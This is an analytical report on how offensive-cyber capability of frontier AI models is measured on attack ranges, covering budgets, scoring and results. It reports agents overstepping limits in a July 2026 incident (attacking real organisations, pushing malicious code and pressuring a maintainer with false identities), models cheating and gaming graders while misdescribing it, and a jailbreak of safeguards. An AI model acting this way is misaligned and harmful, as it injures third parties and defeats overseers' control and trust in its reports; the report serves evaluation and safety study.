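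The threshold is easy to pass. On a range with 32 steps, one extra step in one run out of ten raises the average score by 0.31 percentage points, which gives a rate of 1.04. A score described as "still rising" may therefore have improved only slightly, and the model might not finish the range even with more tokens.

### Comparisons that depend on the budget

The ranking of two models can change as the token budget grows. Suppose one model reaches step 10 of a range within 10 million tokens and never gets further, while another reaches step 10 at 30 million and step 20 by 100 million. The first model is ahead if the test stops at 10 million tokens, but the second is ahead by 10 steps at 100 million.

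Rankings also changed with the token budget on The Last Ones. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison, so an evaluator who stopped there would have ranked it narrowly first. By 100 million tokens it had fallen behind Claude Opus 4.6 and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. A larger budget doesn't always change the rankings. On the narrow tasks, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed models it most resembled, and the matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

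For this reason, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. A single score of 11 steps could come from an agent that was still advancing when its budget ran out or one that had been stuck for most of the run. The curve is still rising at the limit in the first case and flat in the second. It also shows whether a newer model gets further than its predecessor or only reaches the same step with fewer tokens.

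A curve of averages can still mislead. If half the runs finish the range and half stop at step 4, the average falls around the middle, where no run stopped. AISI therefore shades the area between the best and worst run at each budget.

Evaluators also choose how to divide the total number of tokens. They could use 100 million tokens on one long run or on ten runs of 10 million each. On The Last Ones, all ten short runs would have failed to reach the objective, since no model had reached it with fewer than 30 million. Short independent attempts work better on questions that an agent can answer in one go. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget ten ways raised the success rate by 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but by only 3 to 6 points on software and mathematics tasks that take a long series of actions.

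### What the tokens cost

AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Ten runs would cost about $850, which is very little compared with the months of work that go into a hard range. At the developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Runs with the same token budget can therefore differ widely in cost. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

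Newer, harder tests cost more to run. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. With a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have failed.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and three reach the objective, the cost per success is $283. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost no runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget that minimizes it.

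That is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost. It works less well for finding the most a model can do, because a rare success late in a run may be expensive and still matter a great deal to someone assessing risk. Evaluators who want to measure that maximum need to continue until the curve is flat, or report the score as a lower bound.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes writing better prompts, fixing tools, raising the budget and building a scaffold that suits the model. If evaluators do too little of it, they may mistake the effects of a poor set-up for a lack of ability.

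AISI uses a simple scaffold and accepts that a stronger one might produce higher scores. It described its Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved them. AISI also did no special tuning for the open-weight models when it compared them with closed ones, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

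To find a model's limit, evaluators should adapt the set-up to that model as well as they can, but to compare two models they need the same set-up for both. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference in results. A shared scaffold can still suit one model better, so the most careful comparison would report results from both the shared set-up and the adapted ones.

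A scaffold can take over much of the work from the model. In work from 2025, Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Anthropic, built a network modelled on the one attackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They showed that language models could plan and carry out attacks across it, as described in HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks*. Their scaffold, Incalmo, let the model choose high-level actions and left other software to turn them into commands. A success with Incalmo is therefore a result for the model and the scaffold together, and it provides little evidence of whether the model could have handled the details alone.

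Newer models need less such help. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones in AISI's simple scaffold, and on Zero Energy the Astra models built or repaired their own tools. Singer and colleagues' work is still good evidence that scaffolds matter, but the size of the benefit they found in 2025 is a poor guide to how much a specialised scaffold would help a current model.

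### The incident of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave agents internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. This access can legitimately raise a score by saving the agent the work of building a tool, but it can also let the agent reach the objective by routes outside the range.

In July, AISI compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

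AISI noticed the actions on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched the records of all 122 runs with software and expert readers. The earliest action dated from 25 July.

The set-up contributed to this behaviour. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems that were out of bounds, but it included no instructions on how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions.

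The prompt errors also make the scores less reliable, because an agent given wrong information about a task may fail even if it is able to do the task. The runs were also no longer independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. Statistical methods for comparing models usually assume independent runs. Removing the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions would not fully fix the data, because the prompt errors may have affected other runs. The safest course is to discard and repeat every run that had a faulty prompt or material left by an earlier agent.

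AISI has since begun adding detailed network controls to its ranges and now requires a justification for internet access. It is also introducing checks that each task is correctly described and solvable by the intended route, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the Astra models had no internet access when AISI tested them on Zero Energy, and that AISI monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test. These measures make the runs safer, but scores from offline tests are not strictly comparable with those from earlier tests in which agents could download what they needed.

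When an evaluation is meant to run offline, evaluators also have to make sure that it does. Business Standard reports that Irregular meant to isolate a set of CTFs from the internet, but a configuration error left models online. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real website. Irregular paused the evaluations.

### The router error in Zero Energy

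In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router inside the range gave the models a better start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Neither Help Net Security nor Mathur reports how AISI eventually noticed the fault.

The error mainly affects what a success means. The models did not have to break through the outward-facing machines first, so their perfect completion rates are no evidence that they could have. AISI describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that begins after an attacker has got in. The error has much less effect on the evidence about what the models did from there, since they still had to work out for themselves how to take control of the research domain.

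The error also weakens the comparison between models less than it weakens the absolute result. If all three models faced the same router, the error made the range easier for GPT-5.6 Sol too, yet that model still failed every time. The gap between the models might have been larger or smaller on the range AISI meant to build. With a harder start, the Astra models might have failed some runs.

AISI kept the results and disclosed the error alongside them. In the next version, it plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly, so that models start with the extra access only if AISI chooses to give it to them.

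## Scoring partial and complete success

Evaluators can summarise the same set of runs on a range in several ways, and two models can change places depending on the summary.

Suppose two models each make ten runs on a 32-step range with milestones at steps 6, 12, 18, 26 and 32. Model A gets as far as step 20 every time. Model B finishes three times and gets as far as step 8 in the other seven runs. Each finished run takes 60 million tokens and 9 hours. Each unfinished run uses the full limit of 100 million tokens and takes 15 hours. A million tokens costs $1.

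| Measure | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Finished runs ÷ all runs | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| Average steps completed | Steps in all runs ÷ number of runs | 200 ÷ 10 = 20 | (3 × 32 + 7 × 8) ÷ 10 = 15.2 |
| Best run | Most steps in any one run | 20 | 32 |
| Furthest milestone | Last milestone that any run reached | Third | Fifth |
| pass@3 | Chance that at least one of three runs finishes | 0% | 71% |
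| Tokens per success | Tokens in all runs ÷ finished runs | No success in 1,000 million | 880 million ÷ 3 = 293 million |
| Hours per success | Hours in all runs ÷ finished runs | No success in 150 hours | 132 ÷ 3 = 44 |
| Dollars per success | Cost of all runs ÷ finished runs | No success for $1,000 | $880 ÷ 3 = $293 |

Model A completes more steps on average, but Model B leads on every other measure. A company worried about losing the database at the end of the chain has more to fear from Model B, because Model A never reaches it. The average step count is more useful for comparing models that cannot yet finish a range, since their completion rates are all zero.

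The best run and the furthest milestone reached depend heavily on the number of runs. A model with fifteen runs has more chances of a lucky one than a model with five, so these measures are comparable only when both models had the same number of runs.

### Success in at least one of several runs

An attacker who can try again may need only one success. The measure pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k runs reaches the objective:

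pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that finished, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Model B's ten runs can form 120 groups of three. In 35 of those groups no run finished, so pass@3 is 1 − 35 ÷ 120, or 71%. With k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary completion rate of 30%, and with k = 5 it gives 92%. A pass@k score therefore means little unless the evaluator states k. The score may also be too high if a failed attempt alerts a defender and makes the next one harder.

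Authors use the label in different ways. Liu and colleagues use Pass@3 for both the average success rate over three attempts and the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three. On their ranges, GPT-5.5 scores 31.7% on the first measure and 43.9% on the second. Only the second matches the definition above, and it still doesn't measure how often an agent takes over a whole network, because each range contains several scored targets. Two machines captured in separate runs both count, even if no single run captured both.

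A ranking can also change when evaluators run more attempts. On a single attempt, GLM-5.1 solved 17% of Liu and colleagues' range tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 12%. Over three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15% and GLM-5.1 averaged 11%.

### The cost of a success

A finished run by Model B costs $60, but its cost per success is nearly five times that because it fails seven times for every three successes. The two costs are the same for a model that always succeeds.

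Hours per success are easier to misread than tokens or dollars per success, because runs can happen in parallel. Model B took 44 hours of running time per success, but someone who started all ten runs at once would have the first success after nine hours.

### Steps are not equal units

An average gives every step the same weight, even though listing the machines an agent can reach may take one command and obtaining an administrator's login may take hours. A step that blocks the rest of the chain also affects the score far more than its difficulty justifies. Model B fails at step 9 in each unfinished run and so loses 24 steps, though it might have completed the 23 that follow without trouble.

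The average also depends on how finely the designers divided the chain. Suppose they had recorded the twelve steps from 9 to 20 as three larger steps, making a range of 23 steps. Model A would stop at step 11 every time, and Model B would average (3 × 23 + 7 × 8) ÷ 10, or 12.5 steps. Model B would then have the higher average, even though neither model had done anything differently. The completion rate would be the same under either division, which is a good reason to report it next to the average.

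Evaluators could give harder steps more weight, but they would then need to estimate each step's difficulty, and any errors in those estimates would carry over into the score. They also need a rule for steps that an agent skips. An agent that jumps from step 10 to step 25 by an unplanned route has reached step 25 but completed only 11 steps.

Knowing the scoring rule can change what an agent does. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues advised agents that gaining basic access to more machines usually scored better than taking full control of one. An agent that followed this advice might stop at basic access on a machine even if it could have taken full control.

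### What milestones add

A count of how many runs reached each milestone shows where the runs stopped. For the two invented models, it looks like this:

| | Step 6 | Step 12 | Step 18 | Step 26 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Model B has one obstacle, between steps 6 and 12, and every run that got past it finished. If Model B had been making small errors throughout, slightly fewer runs would probably have reached each successive milestone. A better tool or a hint at the obstacle might therefore raise its completion rate a great deal. Three runs are too few to be sure of this, but the average of 15.2 steps doesn't show the pattern at all. Model A's obstacle comes later, and its runs provide no evidence about what it could do beyond that point.

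AISI's chart of average steps completed on The Last Ones has horizontal lines marking the important milestones. The lines show which stage of the attack an average corresponds to, but most runs may have stopped before that stage. For example, Model B's average is above the milestone at step 12, but seven of its ten runs never reached that step.

Readers can recover some of the missing detail if evaluators publish both the average and the completion rate. AISI reported that the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. The three finished runs, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Model B had the same completion rate, but its unfinished runs ended much earlier.

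### Proving that a run succeeded

An agent may claim to have taken over a network when it hasn't, so evaluators look for evidence that only a successful attack should produce. The simplest evidence is a secret the agent has to recover. In some of their web tests, Liu and colleagues put a random string in the application's database and check whether the agent can produce it.

Finding a secret string, or flag, is good evidence that an agent completed the task only if the agent had no easier way to get it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its own tests in 2025 and found that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench problems with the help of solutions published online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Many tried to guess flags, but none guessed correctly.

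Evaluators can also check whether the agent has changed the system. On Liu and colleagues' ranges, for example, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it captures. If a task requires administrator rights, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can write to, so the check can distinguish basic access from full control.

A change in the system can have more than one cause. In one test CAISI describes, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. The model flooded the server with data instead, and the automatic check counted this as a success. CAISI calls this grader gaming, which means satisfying the scoring software without solving the intended task. Several models found similar loopholes in the same set of tests.

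Turing, a company with its own security benchmark, makes such accidents less likely by repeating the attack. It resets the system, changes the secrets, and reruns the agent's proof outside the original session. This works well for an attack that the agent can write as a self-contained program. An attack on a whole range would be harder to replay, because many of the agent's actions depend on what it has just discovered.

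### Partial credit without known steps

Turing gives no credit unless every check passes. Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that scoring only the final outcome is coarse. A model that finds a weakness but can't exploit it gets the same zero as one that never finds it. On FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to separate such cases with planted signs of progress, like the phone app described earlier.

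The signs also include unique files, strings and database entries, and signals showing whether the agent has reached a restricted part of the system. After the run, Irregular gives partial credit for achievements such as finding a real vulnerability, building part of an exploit, or combining several steps without reaching the objective.

Irregular keeps partial credit apart from full solutions, which always require proof such as the hidden value. This is sensible because a single combined score could put a model with many half-finished attacks above one with a few complete ones, as ranking by average steps did with Models A and B. Missing the planted markers is also weaker evidence about progress than reaching them, because an agent that takes a route the designers didn't think of may get a long way without touching one.

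Irregular has experts read runs whose partial results need interpretation. An AI scoring agent can help them by applying criteria based on examples that experts have already graded. A run without the proof does not count as a full solution, even if the scoring agent judges it to be one.

### What a transcript check has to catch

A transcript is the record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Evaluators read transcripts to find successes that the agent didn't earn and failures unrelated to its ability.

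Unearned successes usually come from shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope, such as searching for a published solution or attacking the software that runs the test. An unexpected route that stays within the rules doesn't count. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

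Those figures count attempts, most of which may have achieved nothing. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in them. Reviewers have to examine what the models did and can't rely only on the models' own accounts. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

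Reading every transcript by hand takes too long for large sets of tests. CAISI has language models score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and people then confirm the successful cases. The list may miss methods nobody has thought of. AISI estimated how many cases its own automated monitor misses by testing it on examples people had already identified, and it treats the cheating rates the monitor finds as minimums.

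Failures need checking too. Liu and colleagues' software records whether a run ended normally, ran out of time or steps, or stopped because the agent couldn't log in to the model's servers. A faulty task is harder to spot, because the agent may keep working until its budget runs out. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, so a score of zero on it didn't show that a model lacked the ability.

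Evaluators also have to decide whether to count refusals as failures. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons. Excluding refusals gives a better estimate of skill, but if a model refuses mostly on the hardest ranges, the remaining runs are easier than average and its score will be too high. Evaluators can make this problem visible by reporting success rates with and without refusals. A model that finishes three of ten runs and refuses four has completed 30% of all its runs and 50% of those it didn't refuse.

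Evaluators have to check successes and failures equally carefully, or their corrections will bias the score. Suppose one of Model B's three finished runs relied on a forbidden shortcut, and a server fault ended two of its seven unfinished runs. Checking only the successes would lower the completion rate from 30% to 20%. Checking only the failures would discard the two faulty runs and raise the rate to 3 of 8, or 38%. Checking all ten transcripts gives 2 of 8, or 25%, if the run with the shortcut counts as a failure.

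## What successive models have done on ranges

In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested finished an undefended range in three of ten runs. In December, AISI reported that two models had finished a hardened range in every completed run. The models improved in between, but AISI also changed the network, the agents' starting point and their internet access. Plotting the results on a single curve would make the effects of those changes look like model improvement, so it is safer to compare models only on the same test.

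### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI gave the models in this table ten runs each on the range named, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Range | AISI's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | No run finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | No run finished, average of 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 runs finished, average of 22 steps |
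| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 runs finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 runs finished |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 runs finished |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | July 2026 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | July 2026 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April, AISI reported that the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22. Three of its ten runs completed the range, and they account for 4.8 of the six extra steps because each finished 16 steps beyond Opus 4.6's average. The other seven averaged about 18 steps and account for the remaining 1.2. The comparison is rough, because Opus 4.6's best runs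 also went further than its average. But it suggests that the main advance was that Mythos Preview sometimes completed the range, and that its unfinished runs got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6's runs.

AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it access. The result is evidence of what the model can do when instructed, but it doesn't indicate whether the model would attack anything unprompted.

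AISI's April chart also includes older models, but the evidence on them is thinner. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ten runs of only 10 million tokens, so the chart doesn't show how much further they would have got with ten times the budget. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had runs of 100 million tokens, but only five each.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished twice as many runs as the first. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available, because both checkpoints came from the same model and ran on the same range with the same token limit. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

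The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The earlier one got stuck in the ordinary office-computing steps, and GPT-5.5 had trouble in the same part of the range, according to The Decoder. In three of its ten runs, the newer checkpoint got past those steps and completed the attack on the industrial control system. AISI didn't say in its May report where the other seven runs ended. If they also stopped in the office-computing steps, the industrial part may be fairly easy for a model that reaches it, but if they stopped later, it may be the harder part.

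### The two counts for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 2 of 10 runs according to gentic.news, which covered AISI's original test in April, but in 3 of 10 according to AISI's own report in May.

AISI doesn't explain the change. The May report says that the new figures for Mythos Preview come from a newer checkpoint, but it doesn't say the same about GPT-5.5. AISI may have tested a later version of GPT-5.5 or run ten more attempts with the same version. It may also have repeated a run that a technical fault had cut short, or changed its verdict on one run after reading the transcript.

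The reason AISI's figure changed affects how much evidence there is. If AISI ran ten new attempts with the same version, GPT-5.5 has finished 5 of 20 runs. If AISI corrected a single run, the true count is 3 of 10. The later figure is the better one to quote, but a ranking of GPT-5.5 against the first Mythos Preview checkpoint shouldn't depend on it, because a single run would change whether they are tied.

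By either count, a model from a second developer could finish the range, so the first completion probably didn't depend on some peculiarity of Anthropic's model. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to finish it in AISI's tests, after GPT-5.4 had finished none of its ten runs.

### Open-weight models

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which AISI describes as a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI didn't consider at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it treats the range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has few ranges.

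A lag in months can understate the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched a model from the previous November, but by the time AISI tested it, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had finished the whole range. The lag measures how long an open-weight model took to reach an old level of performance, and the closed models had improved unusually fast since then.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, cited a lag of four to six months from AISI's work and concluded that open models would probably have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. His forecast assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps as quickly as they caught up with earlier models. AISI had warned in its July report that its results don't predict whether these developers will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Haigh may well be right, but no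 open-weight model has yet produced a range result that supports his forecast.

### Zero Energy

AISI published its first results from Zero Energy on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Result | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

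Help Net Security, Engadget and Mathur all report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but none of them says how many times it tried or how far it got. If it failed twelve times, it was clearly much less capable on this range than either Astra model, but if it failed only two or three times, it might still be able to solve the range occasionally. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, though the Astra models' perfect scores make a large one likely in either case.

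GPT-6.2 Astra took 36% as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost 39% as much. Faster servers could explain some of the time saved but not the lower cost, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably also did less work per solve, unless OpenAI charged less per token. Its fastest run cost about $50 and took about a third of the median time, but an attacker could not know in advance which attempt would be that quick.

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve 15.4-hour runs would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. The median is therefore the time one agent needs, and someone with enough money could make many attempts in the same period.

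A run counted as solved when the agent recovered the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's main administrator account. AISI calls this a narrow goal. An agent that recovered the hash had the means to control the research systems, but it didn't have to find particular files, copy them out or stay in the network unnoticed.

### Behaviour AISI had not seen before

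On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and combined what they learned from different systems. Their work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and communication protocols. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any of its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

The range may explain part of the change. On The Last Ones, the designers had planted weaknesses that led to the objective, and agents with internet access could download tools. Agents therefore had less need to investigate an unfamiliar service or repair a broken tool. Earlier models may have been capable of more experimentation than those ranges required.

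Irregular's tests support this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had already done similar research in *FrontierCyber*, which also has no planted path. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the model searched a phone for a flaw by listing the installed applications, examining the relevant system components one after another, and writing its own software to take their code apart. The model found a previously unknown vulnerability, but it never solved Zero Energy.

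So experimentation alone probably did not separate the models. The phone was a single product, while Zero Energy required an agent to use what it learned on one system against another, over many hours. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse when a task required it to reason consistently over a long period, which fits this account. Transcripts of its failed runs on Zero Energy would be a better test. If GPT-5.6 Sol formed good hypotheses there and then lost track of them, the Astra models' advantage lies mainly in persistence. If it never formed them, the advantage lies at least partly in security research.

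According to Engadget, AISI also inferred from the new behaviour that the Astra models can probably do more than it measured. The perfect scores also suggest this, because a range that a model always solves can't show the upper limit of its ability. Constantin adds that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

These results are for the models without their cyber safeguards. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may be smaller in the public versions, because OpenAI says the newer model is much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. OpenAI bases that claim on its own programme of internal and external testing. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, six hours of work produced a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.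 OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Irregular's tests of OpenAI models

Irregular has tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attack scenarios. The early gains were moderate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success, but gives no percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not, and Irregular judged it only slightly stronger overall. GPT-6 Astra, the next model, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures in this table come from Irregular's direct comparison of the two.

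| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra seems to have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol's average on CyScenarioBench both by solving more scenarios and by succeeding more often on those it could solve. It solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 7 of 11 in an earlier test. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the scenarios it could solve, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 44%. The two sets of scenarios differ slightly, so these figures are approximate.

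GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, but it still failed about two in five attempts at the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. CyScenarioBench has simulated employees who may become suspicious and monitoring that responds to the agent, and Zero Energy has neither. Irregular may also have set a smaller budget than AISI or used a different scaffold. Without runs that change one of these conditions at a time, we can't tell which of them caused the failures.

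The two testers also use the word "hardened" differently. AISI applies it to Zero Energy, a network with good security practices and automatic protection on its machines. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but most of its targets are individual products, some with very strong protections. Neither model solved any challenge in the Elite band. The two conclusions are compatible because an agent can take over a well-run network by combining weaknesses in its configuration, even if it cannot break the best-protected product on the market.

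The conditions of a FrontierCyber challenge also affect how much a success means. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the script engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox on an ordinary computer. The result counts as a success because the model met its objective, but it was not a complete attack on the browser.

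### Ranges from Fudan University

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested on AgentCyberRange. It solved an average of 31.7% of the range tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks.

The 31.7% on AgentCyberRange and GPT-5.5's 30% completion rate on The Last Ones measure different things. The AgentCyberRange figure is the share of separately scored targets the model reached, with only two hours per attempt, whereas 30% on The Last Ones means that it carried out the whole attack in three runs out of ten.

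Open-weight models also appear to lag less in the Fudan results than in AISI's. Over three attempts at Fudan, GLM-5.1 averaged 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15%. On AISI's ranges, the later GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is two versions older than Opus 4.7. The small difference at Fudan may reflect how hard the test was for both models, since scores tend to bunch together near zero. Safeguards may also have lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score, if it held back in runs other than the 12 refusals that Liu and colleagues excluded. AISI's result is therefore the better guide to what the models can do without safeguards.

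### Who arranged the tests

AISI, a government body, built or commissioned its own ranges and scored the runs itself. It depends on developers for early access to closed models and for versions without cyber safeguards. It didn't need developers' cooperation for the open-weight models, which it chose itself and ran through other companies' servers.

Irregular says it worked with OpenAI on all three of its evaluations, but its reports don't say who paid for them. The reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra use identical words to thank OpenAI for its commitment to testing. OpenAI had reasons to want both high and low scores, since a capable model attracts customers but a dangerous one may need restrictions. The large gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is more convincing because AISI also found a large gain between them on a range OpenAI didn't build.

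Access also determines which models have results. So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test models from other developers. These results therefore can't yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google at this kind of attack.

### What changed besides the model

Most changes between The Last Ones and Zero Energy made the attack harder. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted path, and AISI had switched off internet access. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access in AISI's range tests that July, so even its own results from the two periods come from different conditions. Zero Energy was still easier than it might have been, because the router error gave the agents a better start, one Windows protection was off, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

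Zero Energy is almost certainly the harder range, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score there is good evidence that it is more capable than a model that finishes The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. The score doesn't show how much more capable it is. Nobody has reported how the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint does on Zero Energy, which it might solve in some runs.

Scores can also change when the model stays the same. In Irregular's first report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. In the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. If the second set was the first plus 29 new challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol again solved 19 of the old ones, it would have solved 15 of the new ones, or more than half. Either the new challenges were much easier, or the model did better on the old ones, perhaps with a different scaffold or a larger budget.

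On the same set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Comparing Sol's score from the first report with Astra's from the second would make the increase look fourfold. Sol's average on CyScenarioBench barely changed between the reports, from 28% on 11 scenarios to 27% on 10.

The timing of a run can affect its result on FrontierCyber. In one challenge, Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to run code outside a restricted environment. The environment's developers had published a fix for a flaw in their public code 55 minutes before the run began. The model found the fix, inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw, and completed the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. A model tested a day earlier would have had to find the flaw without that clue.

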